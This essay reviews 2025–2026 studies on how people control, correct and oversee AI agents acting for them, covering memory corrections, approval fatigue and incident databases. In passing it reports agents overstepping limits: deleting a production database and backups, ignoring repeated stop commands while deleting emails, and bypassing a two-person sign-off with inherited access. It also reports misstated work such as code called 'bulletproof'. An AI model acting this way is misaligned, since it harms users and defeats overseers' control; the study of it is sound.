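*AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things people might mean by control. Process control is control over the experience of using AI, such as shaping what it writes. Outcome control is being able to achieve what you want with it. Maya has process control if she can rewrite the agent's message, and outcome control if Lena forgives her.

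Two studies used a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. In the second, people who felt more able to shape the AI's output also felt more in control and reported greater gains in what they could do. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to give users more say, but the influence, control and gains are all people's own impressions. Skilled users might feel more in control and also get more done without one causing the other. Someone could also feel in control because an agent often asks permission, even if they never read what they are approving.

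*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and, as its title indicates, links how people use AI to the gains in agency they perceive. That makes it more important to check whether those perceptions are accurate, for instance by testing whether people who feel in control of an agent notice when it does something they didn't want.

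Iyer and colleagues also distinguish the long-term preferences that people express from immediate desires that they often regret. Anthropic found a similar split in conversations that might undermine people's agency. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on what the AI told them.

The timing of a control therefore affects which of a person's wishes it serves. When Maya answers an approval request, she acts on what she wants at that moment. A limit can hold the agent to what she decided on a calmer day, and undo lets her act on what she thinks the next morning. Suppose she wants to be a friend who writes her own apologies. Late at night, she may still be relieved to approve the agent's draft. A rule that the agent must never draft apologies, and should remind her to write them, would serve her aspiration better than another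 approval button.

In their first study, Iyer and colleagues asked people about these aspirations. Users mainly valued AI for getting tasks done, finding information and learning. Social and emotional benefits were less common and less important to them. Many people might therefore welcome a rule that stops the agent from helping with apologies. But an aspiration can become outdated too. If Maya later finds that she writes kinder messages when she starts from a draft, the agent will keep refusing to help until she changes the rule.

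## How do people correct an agent's picture of their values?

Suppose Maya's agent gives $150 of her $200 to malaria treatment and $50 to the food bank every month. One month Maya cancels the payments and sends each charity $100. She has overridden the agent but hasn't told it anything about herself, so the next month it splits the money $150 to $50 again.

Even an agent that tries to learn from the override can't be sure why Maya made it. She may care more about her own town than the agent assumed. She may dislike ranking good causes at all, in which case a third charity should get an equal share too. Or she may have wanted to help the food bank only that month, because it had flooded. The agent should change its picture of Maya in the first two cases but not in the third.

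Builders of agents run into this problem because people tend to correct an agent's work but not its memory. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes software that looks for corrections in ordinary conversation and separates those that apply to one situation from those that should last. Maya would have to repeat a lasting correction if the software discarded it, and a correction meant only for the flood would become a permanent rule if the software kept it.

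*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, cites work in which agents recalled a user's correction but still violated it most of the time. The proposed fix is to turn each correction into a small rule that the agent must satisfy before it can finish a task.

A correction also does not change the agent's past work. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI representatives join discussions for their users. If a user corrects the representative's memory, its later contributions change, but the user has to find and revise the earlier ones by hand, and the most active agents leave the most to revise. Most users never revise anything. Over 22 days, 13 users took only 48 actions on their agents' contributions, including both approvals and edits, and an email reminding them to review may have prompted some of those.

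### Misalignment diaries

People may find it easier to say what is wrong with an agent's picture of them just after it has misjudged them. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers who used language models for their work to keep a "misalignment diary" for two weeks. Misalignment could be any moment when a response didn't fit what made sense, felt right or seemed important. Each time, participants wrote down what they had wanted and why, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

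The participants then met for about three hours in four groups of three, one group in person and the others online. In the first half, each person shared two diary entries, and the group worked back from what had happened to why it mattered and which value was at stake. The organisers gave them a definition of values but no list to choose from. Each group then picked one kind of misalignment to work on.

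In the second half, the groups restated that problem as a goal. Participants chose pictures that showed how they wanted to work with the model, and drew verbs from them such as "guiding" and "questioning". The pictures were meant to get people past the habit of fixing everything by rewording the prompt. Finally, participants designed an interface from a kit of buttons, sliders and displays. One participant chose goat herding, because goats are less obedient than sheep and a few always wander off, and wanted clearer signals about how "rogue" the goats might be.

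This participant had asked how to protect people who might become distressed during a study. The model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would make the research less true to lived experience. The participant's group aimed to work carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people. The participant designed an interface that would show researchers the assumptions about knowledge behind the model's advice before they acted on it.

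Many of the other entries were about plain errors. Models invented sources, misquoted authors and described code as "bulletproof" when it didn't work. One person spent longer prompting for a figure than drawing it would have taken. Other entries were closer to a clash of values. For example, a broad request for publications on movements against slavery returned mostly American material. A few participants had nothing to report.

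An invented source is an error whatever the user's values, so the diaries don't show how often models misjudge people's values. Participants still connected such errors to values, especially scientific integrity and reliability. Arzberger and colleagues also found that values rarely came up explicitly until something had gone wrong, which supports asking about them then.

Most people who responded to a misalignment when it happened reworded the request or added examples. One used "a bit of angry wording". These repairs may fix one conversation without affecting the next. The researchers illustrate four roles that participants imagined for themselves in the longer term.

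| Role | What the user does | What participants designed for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrator | Adjusts the model to fit their situation and values | Sliders between competing values, a way to mark a request as misunderstood, a rewind function |
| Sensemaker | Works out how the model interprets the world | A map of where an answer's material comes from, a display of how the model read the prompt |
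| Boundary setter | Decides when not to use the model | A daily limit, a guide to when the model is likely to be useful |
| Community steward | Builds shared habits with other users | A library of good prompts, a monument showing the environmental cost of everyone's use |

People can't correct a picture of their values that they haven't seen, so they need the sensemaker's tools before the calibrator's. One participant combined the two by adding a compass to the map, so that a user who noticed an American slant could turn the model towards another region. A similar display might show Maya that her agent ranks lives saved above helping neighbours, and let her adjust that ranking with a slider. But many moral views are conditional, and a slider can't express a view like "more for the food bank when it floods".

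The boundary setter limits what the agent is used for instead of correcting it, and several groups defended this as a legitimate way to act on one's values. If Maya stops using the agent for messages to friends, its mistaken picture of her friendships can stay uncorrected without doing much harm.

Nobody has built these interfaces, and some of the designs don't specify what moving a control would do. Participants found it hard to identify the value at issue in a bad response, and harder to design an interface around that value. They were academics recruited through personal networks, and they used chatbots that gave advice rather than agents that acted for them. Arzberger and colleagues add that correcting a system takes work, and that companies shouldn't make users responsible for repairing it.

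### Turning a ruling into a rule

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that saves people's corrections. The system organises a university seminar series by writing to speakers, tracking their replies and proposing next steps. Users can edit its policies, which are plain-English rules on matters such as when to stop chasing someone who doesn't reply. They can also edit its email templates and its "stop hooks", which are rules that make it pause when no policy covers a situation.

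To explain the system, the researchers follow an imaginary organiser called Lee. A professor asks Lee whether she can give her talk over Zoom. No policy covers this, so the agent pauses and asks Lee, who types "Zoom is allowed." The agent drafts a reply for him to approve and saves a new policy, so it doesn't have to ask when another speaker makes the same request.

Lee's ruling now serves as a correction, but it may be too broad. Perhaps he agreed because the professor is hard to get, and would still expect a student from his own building to turn up. He can narrow the policy because it is written in a panel next to his work, but only if he notices that it is wrong.

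The agent also learns from edits. In his first email, Lee changes the date format and adds that his advisor recommended the speaker. The new format suits every email, but the recommendation belongs only in emails to speakers the advisor recommended. The system leaves this distinction to the language model and tells it to be smart about which recipients an earlier edit suits.

Ten people tried the system over two consecutive days. Each day they scheduled four speakers, played by language models, for four seminar dates, and no real emails went out. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 before the first session to nearly 6.8 after the second. Their comfort with letting it draft and send emails rose from about 3 to 4.3. The effort they reported fell from 3.20 in the first session to 1.88 in the second, though this change just missed the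 usual threshold for statistical significance.

Comfort with letting the agent email a speaker for clarification, without checking with the user, didn't change significantly. One participant explained that the plan and the policies usually don't cover such emails. So people became more willing to delegate what their rules covered, but still wanted to handle the rest themselves.

The study had no comparison group using a version without editable rules, so part of the change could come from practice, or from two days without the risk of offending a real professor. Greater comfort also doesn't prove that the agent understood its users better, though one participant said they edited less on the second day because the agent had picked up their style. All ten participants used generative AI daily, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that people less familiar with it might have more trouble getting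 started.

Two organisers later practised in simulation for at least two hours, then used the system to plan two real seminar series and a workshop panel, over 4 to 12 days each. They kept the right to approve every action. The rules they had prepared worked in predictable cases, but they had to keep changing policies and tone because, as one said, "real life is super complex". In a separate test on 100 messages, the part of the system that decides whether a situation needs the user's attention was right 93% of the time. Its errors could lead the agent to ask needless questions or to not ask when it should have.

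### Saying and showing

Lee told the agent about Zoom but showed it his preferred date format by making an edit. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an agent learns more from being told or being shown.

Ellis and Huang analysed data from 267 American adults who made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a sure sum against an 80% chance of a larger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one agent and the written instructions to another, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

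The participants made those new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

| What the agent knew about the person | Choices it predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
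| The 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically reliable but small, less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger relative to how much each improved on an agent with no information, which scored 65%. Instructions added six percentage points and choices added nine. Two choices did as well as the instructions, provided the choices weren't between lotteries where nearly everyone chooses the same way.

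Most of the gap seems to come from how people wrote. When Claude described a person's preferences from the same choices, its description was about as useful as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. Claude's descriptions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for people's own instructions. It is unclear whether people lacked the words or the patience, but the gap was smaller among those who described themselves as patient. Descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, however, did no better than people's own instructions.

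Choices had the biggest advantage among people whose preferences are hard to describe. Suppose someone prefers a sure prize *M* to an 80% chance of a bigger prize *H*. If *u* is how much they value each prize, and getting nothing is worth 0, standard theory represents this as

*u*(*M*) > 0.8 × *u*(*H*)

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × *u*(*M*) > 0.2 × *u*(*H*), so the same person should prefer a 25% chance of *M* to a 20% chance of *H*. Many people switch to *H*. Ellis and Huang looked for four reversals like this one. People who showed none of them were about equally predictable from their choices and from their written instructions. Each reversal made a person harder to predict, especially from their instructions.

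The participants couldn't tell which method suited them. The agent that learned from their choices worked better for 46% of them, the agent that followed their written instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among participants without a tie, 56% picked the better agent when they had to choose one, which isn't reliably different from chance. A setting that lets users choose between "learn from what I do" and "follow what I write" would therefore not help much by itself.

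### From lotteries to moral values

The same result may hold for moral values. If people struggle to describe how they weigh money against risk, they will probably also struggle to describe how they weigh honesty against kindness. The teacher in Hegemann and colleagues' example might have left her exception for emergencies out of her instructions, but it would have shown in her decisions.

But Ellis and Huang could treat each later choice as the right answer because someone who takes the sure money presumably wants it. Moral choices are harder to interpret, since people sometimes disapprove of the ones they make. If Maya blames work three times for things she forgot, an agent that learns from her behaviour will infer that she is fine with excuses. Her statements aren't a perfect guide either, since she may write that she is always honest because it sounds good. Ellis and Huang say that temptation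 and the wish to look good may make statements and choices differ, and that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

An agent can also learn less from a moral choice. The 13 lotteries were similar problems with known odds, whereas Maya might apologise to a friend four times a year for four unrelated reasons. Her choices also don't show her reasons, as in the food bank example.

So the experiment supports letting an agent learn from a person's choices, but not treating those choices as conclusive evidence of what the person values. It would be better for the agent to write a description based on Maya's choices and let her edit it. Claude's descriptions were nearly as accurate as the raw choices, so using a description need not lose much accuracy. If Maya reads "You usually blame work when you forget something", she can replace it with "Don't make excuses for me." The agent may then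 get worse at predicting what she would have written herself, but it will represent her better.

Someone also has to decide whether an agent should follow a person's choices or their instructions when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both in cases where they led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Unless the user can set which takes priority, it depends on which model the agent's maker used.

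### What agents assume by default

An agent has to make choices even when it knows nothing about its user. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the choices four web-browsing agents made in 14 tasks, such as buying milk, booking a flight and picking a restaurant, on copies of real websites. In some runs, the agent was given only the task. In others, it acted for an imaginary woman called Sarah, who had either one of six broad values, such as tradition or frugality, or one of six narrower preferences, such as vegan food or luxury. The analysis covers 427 completed runs.

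Without a user profile, the agents favoured cheap or popular products, which the researchers describe as frugality and conformity. All the milk they bought was among the cheapest 40% of the options, and all the headphones were in the cheapest quarter. When price didn't decide the choice, they often relied on ratings. The price figures come from only a handful of purchases, because there were just 55 runs without a profile across the 14 tasks, about four per task. Still, a user who never mentions money may get an agent that prioritises saving it, which could be wrong for a present meant to make up with someone, even if it is fine for milk.

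A stated profile changed what the agents did. When the profile emphasized tradition, they looked for family-owned cafés, and when it emphasized universalism, which includes concern for nature, they picked organic products. Runs with the same profile shared more of their action sequences than runs with different profiles (0.17 versus 0.08, where 1 would be the same mix of steps). Agents usually went straight to a matching search or filter when given a narrower preference, but they first had to work out what a broad value meant on that website.

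But agents didn't always use the profile in their final decision. One agent planned to find a family-owned café for Sarah, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Agents acting for a frugal Sarah consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when similar ones without a badge cost less. Agents running on GPT-4o finished in 2.6 steps on average on pages with discount badges, compared with 5.9 on pages without them. The badges appeared only in some tasks, and shopping tasks took fewer steps anyway, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of task. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by cues like badges.

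If Maya checked her correction by reading the agent's reasoning, she might see "Maya values tradition" and conclude that the correction had worked, even though the agent had chosen by star rating. She would have to check what the agent bought instead.

Agents can also apply a profile too widely. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness in agents' memories, then gave the agents professional tasks where the traits were irrelevant. The traits affected the actions of all eight models. The models chose worse settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to expose the problem, so it is probably rarer in ordinary use. Still, the results suggest that Maya should write "I'm careful with money when I shop for myself"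 instead of "I'm careful with money", or her agent may economise on backing up her company's files.

### When values change

An accurate picture can also go out of date. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), tests of agents' memory usually assume that whatever a user said once stays true. The people interviewed about AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) wanted the companions' memory of them to stay current. One thought a companion should remember a passing mood for a week at most. Another, who was sometimes outgoing, objected to being treated as introverted in every situation. An agent could easily mistake that kind of variation between situations for a change over time.

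Agents aren't yet good at noticing real changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios in which new information conflicted with old. The models often accepted an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it, and they struggled when one change implied others. For example, if Maya mentions that she has left her job, the agent should also stop keeping her evenings free for work calls.

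How the agent's memory works also matters. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a simulated user who gives up pork and spicy food. One memory system kept a running summary and crossed out her old tastes. Another searched past records for relevant entries and often missed her new preferences or buried them under old ones.

An agent's running summary of a person's values can change even when the values haven't. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference can grow stronger each time an agent rewrites its notes. If Maya says "I'd rather keep Sundays free", the notes might eventually read "Maya never sees anyone on Sundays". Keeping her original words, with the date, would guard against this. *HabitusMem* (2026) similarly records the evidence for each belief about a user, where the belief applies and whether it still holds.

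*HabitusMem* assumes that an agent should act on the user's current preferences. That seems right for its example, choosing which wine to order, but the assumption needs an argument for moral values. Suppose Tom, at 25, tells his agent to give a tenth of his pay to charity and not to let him talk his way out of it, but at 35 tells it to stop.

The older Tom has a strong case. He is the one paying, and he knows things he didn't know at 25, such as what it costs to raise a child. An agent that obeyed the younger Tom forever would also be outside its only user's control. The younger Tom's case is that he expected to find good reasons for keeping the money and asked in advance for help resisting them.

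I think Tom's later values should normally override his earlier ones, provided that he states them deliberately. If he skips one donation in an expensive month, an agent that learns from his choices shouldn't conclude that his values have changed. If Tom asked the agent to hold him to something, it could wait for a period he chose beforehand, perhaps a month, show him what he wrote at 25, and then do what he decides. Earlier wishes have to count for more when a patient can no longer speak, which is why it mattered that people in the end-of-life workshops could revise their settings while they were well.

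People are still bound by their promises to others after their values change. If Tom has told the food bank to expect his money until June, the agent should remind him of that before it cancels anything.

The agent also has less reason to follow a person's later values if it helped to produce them. Suppose it has steered Tom towards discounts for years because it chose cheap options by default, and he has come to see himself as someone who doesn't spend much on others. If the agent then treats this as his current preference, it is partly following its own default. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that users should be able to easily find, inspect and edit an agent's memory, including what it has inferred about them. Tom would also need to see how that memory had changed over time. He might then notice that a note describing him as generous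 disappeared a few months after the agent started choosing the presents he gives.

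## Do the controls people ask for protect them?

Most people want to approve an agent's important actions before it takes them. But an approval request protects them only if they read it, recognise what is wrong and still have time to say no. Much of the evidence on whether people do this comes from programmers, some of whom already answer such requests all day.

### How people answer permission requests

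*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a later survey of 115. When an agent asks to do something, practitioners mainly weigh how much the action could affect, how risky it is and whether it fits the task they set. They also consider how well they know the agent and whether it is working in an isolated environment. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only requests, and 67.3% were less willing to grant requests that didn't match the task.

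About 59% of these practitioners would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. They were probably thinking of coding agents, which seldom need it. Maya's agent can't answer Lena without access to Maya's messages, so anyone who uses a personal agent this way has already given it access that most of these practitioners would refuse.

Fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, although 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. About a third said they skim the requests, and a fifth said they approve them by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

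Part of the reason is approval fatigue: people have to approve so much that they stop paying close attention. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Deadlines have a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they wouldn't read anything and would just test the result and ship it. In the survey, 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

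Tired people are still selective about which requests they skip. About three-quarters of respondents look more carefully when an agent wants to change or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. That is a sensible way to ration attention, but it would let a bad apology through, because after typing "Answer Lena for me," Maya expects a request to send Lena a message.

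### An invented month of requests

Some invented numbers show how much a partial reader can miss. Suppose Maya's agent sends her 1,200 requests a month, about 40 a day, and 1% of them are for something she wouldn't want. She reads 30% of the requests, chosen at random, and recognises the problem in 80% of the bad ones she reads. The number she stops is

1,200 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 3

There were 12 bad requests, so she approves the other nine. She has also read 360 requests to catch those three.

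A high approval rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* links the two, citing a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In the invented month, Maya approves 99.75% of requests, but she would still approve 99% if she read every one and made no mistakes, because nearly all of them are fine. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know what share of the bad requests people approve.

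### Editing the plan and approving each step

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often each group got the correct result.

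| Task | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change some alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

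Involvement helped when the agent had made a mistake that people could fix. The currency plan put two trades in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade unless someone split the step. The trip plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could change the agent's steps sometimes caught this, though more than three-quarters of their trips were still wrong.

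When the plan was already good, people often made it worse. The alarm plan needed no changes, but success fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit only the plan. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups' results didn't differ reliably. Being involved also took more effort and left people less confident.

He and colleagues had expected involvement to improve people's judgement of when to trust the agent. After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted this trust as calibrated if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Participants' trust was calibrated 50% of the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. That is hardly better than the 48% they would have achieved by trusting every plan, since 717 of the 1,488 plans were perfect.

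This measure is a little unfair to the participants. It counts the credit card plan as imperfect, yet the agent got that task right 78% of the time without help, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because it never worked unless someone edited it, yet 80% to 89% of those who couldn't edit it trusted it. He and colleagues suggest that well-organised plans look convincing even when they are wrong.

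The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and participants were working on someone else's errands for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. People might check their own flights more carefully. A newer agent would make fewer mistakes, so needless edits could matter more. Each of these tasks also had a correct answer, but when Maya edits a draft to Lena, a change that looks unnecessary to someone else may be the part she cares about most.

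### Watching an agent work

Having to approve an agent's steps interrupts people, while watching it work lets them step in when they choose. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent that draws in the design program Figma and shows each step on the page as it works. Ten professional designers used it to make parts of a website and then a whole page.

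All ten participants could anticipate the agent's next steps, and five noticed it misinterpreting the task before it finished. Four realised their own instructions had been unclear. One said they didn't need to read a paragraph of explanation because they could see the agent making a button. Eight said watching made them more aware of how they wanted things done.

But the designers couldn't do much with what they saw, because the agent didn't distinguish its own changes from theirs. It sometimes undid or misread their work, and the designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

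Son and colleagues then built Cleo, an agent that tries to work out whether a person's edit is feedback or separate work it should leave alone. Ten people used it over two days. In 31.8% of 214 turns, they worked at the same time as the agent. In other turns they left it alone, watched, gave directions or stopped it. Their reasons for stepping in included having a new idea and seeing a mismatch with the task. These figures describe how people divide their attention when they can join in, but they don't measure whether the designs improved.

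Watching an agent work suits design tasks because the user can see a misplaced button as soon as it appears. If Maya watched her agent write to Lena, she would see the sentence about the meeting, but not the agent's decision to leave out that she forgot. She would also have to be there while it wrote, and she delegated the reply because she was busy.

### Failures people can catch

Users notice some failures just by talking to the agent. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, 15 of the 17 people who rated agents giving in to them against the evidence reported experiencing it, compared with 5 of 17 for agents getting around a security control. Getting around a security control may be rarer, or users may notice it less often. Across all 23 kinds of failure, the ones that participants considered easier to notice were also reported by more of them.

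Approval requests don't help with some of the serious failures that people expected to miss, such as agents acting without asking when they should have, or giving too much power to agents working under them. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, either. About 11.5% of the failures on Reddit involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan its user had approved.

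*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents that had already caused harm, drawn from two public databases, into 12 kinds of failure and notes how much the system was doing on its own. The incidents show what happened when people tried to step in. The counts don't show how common each failure is, because the databases contain what journalists and others chose to report.

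In 60 incidents the problem was visible but nobody had time to prevent it, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous systems. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another 42 incidents, people tried to stop the system or hand over to a human and failed. One woman saw an OpenClaw agent deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and shut it down. She worked on AI alignment at Meta, so lack of expertise was probably not the problem.

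Even stopping an agent quickly doesn't undo what it has already done. One agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place. Its user might have approved "test the booking system" without realizing this could happen, and the stranger had no chance to approve or refuse the action.

### Authority that outlasts the task

Some failures happen without the agent asking for approval, because it already has permission. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which permission given for one purpose extended to others. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. Two people were supposed to sign off such changes, but Kiro had inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed that rule. The deletion took a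 service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

Kiro seems to have had too much authority from the moment it started on the bug, although Wang and colleagues classify the incident as a failure that develops over time. Microsoft Copilot is a better example of permission that lasts too long, because it kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

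A personal agent could do both. Suppose Maya gives her agent access to all her messages so that it can answer Lena. Three months later, while planning a colleague's leaving party, the agent mentions something Lena wrote in confidence. It hasn't asked for new access, so Maya has had no chance to refuse. Reading approval requests carefully wouldn't help here. Maya would need the access to end once the agent had answered Lena, or a reminder that the agent still had it.

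Permission can also be too broad within a single task. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the person hadn't asked for.

### The case that agents push people out of the loop

Companies and regulators often respond to worries about agents by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises the system and can intervene. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents gradually make people worse at overseeing them.

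They argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, while its user is also trying to get something done. Most of the decisions are routine, so people develop quick habits for handling them and find it hard to switch to careful thought when an unusual one comes up. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the task itself and become less able to judge whether the agent did it well. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, in which the people who must step in when a system fails become less prepared to do so as the system improves.

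Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could make the problem worse by training agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, the agent learns to write more of them. The researchers present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it in a product.

The first part of the argument is the best supported, since practitioners do say that they skim, skip and stop caring. The evidence that people lose skill is weaker, at least for the decisions discussed here. It includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. If Maya lets her agent write her apologies for a year, she may become worse at recognising a good one. But she could also learn from its drafts, as the woman in Singapore did when ACPAgent gave her words for what she felt.

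Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Adapting can also make people less careful, as it did with some practitioners over time. But experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, so experience doesn't always make people passive.

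Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong, and can pull people towards the agent's answer before they have formed their own. They also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate supervisors and have people practise without AI. An employer could do this, but Maya has nobody to take over from her.

### Better-placed controls

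Mitchell and colleagues suggest three measures that don't require people to read more: limiting what an agent may do without approval, grouping related actions so the user can review them together, and requiring explicit checks before consequential steps.

Return to the invented month, and suppose Maya's agent now asks only before it messages someone, pays for something or permanently deletes a file. That leaves 60 requests, which include 8 of the 12 bad ones. With so few to read, she reads 90% and still recognises 80% of the problems:

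8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 6

She catches twice as many bad requests by reading 54 requests instead of 360. The other four bad requests go ahead without her seeing them, so the design works only if those actions are harmless or easy to reverse. Someone also has to sort the requests correctly, and I chose the numbers on the assumption that they mostly would.

Tests of some of these ideas have had mixed results. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They approved each action themselves, left the review to a model, or wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either other method. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running. When they could write standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which turned the rules back into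 approval requests.

This is evidence against relying on users to write their own limits, but it is weaker evidence against firm limits themselves. A rule that the agent can't spend more than $200 doesn't depend on Maya paying attention that evening. If people tend to choose "ask" when they write rules, makers should probably set some firm limits by default and let users loosen them.

The same paper describes how Zhou and colleagues tested when an agent should ask for confirmation. Their 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming everything at the end. Confirming along the way can stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the job, but a preference for it doesn't show that people catch more mistakes.

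The case for reversible actions rests mostly on incidents and on what people say they consider. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can add an undo button later if the action destroyed whatever was needed to reverse it. An agent that can only move files to a recycle bin is therefore safer than one that can erase them, even if the second has a good approval screen. The practitioners' answers suggest that an approval request should state whether the action can be undone. None of the studies here compares how people fare with and without these measures.

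Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its user catches them. This would measure how often people approve something bad, which the 93% figure can't show. The test might annoy people, and a planted error mustn't reach Lena. The researchers also cite early evidence that people may like a system less when it stops them from relying on it too much, which gives companies a reason to leave such checks out.

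### What an approval screen leaves out

These studies almost exclusively examine mistakes that a careful reader could recognise from the action itself, such as a missing trade or a deleted file, but a value-laden decision can go wrong even when the action looks fine.

Suppose the screen shows only "Send reply to Lena?" Maya can check that the message is going to the right person, much as a quarter of the practitioners look mainly at a request's command or title. If the screen shows the full text, she can read "I'm so sorry about Thursday. My meeting ran until nine." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the meeting kept her from dinner, when in fact she forgot. The agent has decided that sparing Maya embarrassment matters more than being candid with Lena, but the screen doesn't show that decision.

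The charity payment has the same problem. The screen would show Maya the two amounts, but not how the agent ranked the causes or that an even split was possible.

Refusing an action doesn't tell the agent much either. If Maya rejects the message, the agent may try again with "Work has been hectic", the same excuse in other words. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Maya needs a way to say "no excuses" as well as "not this message". Her approvals are ambiguous too, because she may approve a message only because she is tired, and an agent that learns from her approvals may conclude that she prefers messages like it.

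An agent could explain its value judgement, but the explanation might not match what drove the choice. It seems better to show Maya two drafts, one that mentions the meeting and one that says "I forgot, and I'm sorry", because she can judge them without trusting the agent's explanation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering alternatives like this before consequential steps, and also having people record their own view before they see the agent's. ACPAgent already had participants record their view first. Some still accepted the opposite of their first choice, but the record made the change visible.

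Researchers could test these screens by giving people drafts that contain a true but misleading excuse and counting how many they send under each design. Deciding when to show two drafts is harder, since Maya won't want two for every message. The agent would have to recognise that mentioning the meeting is a moral choice. If it treats the meeting as a harmless calendar detail, it won't offer her the other draft.
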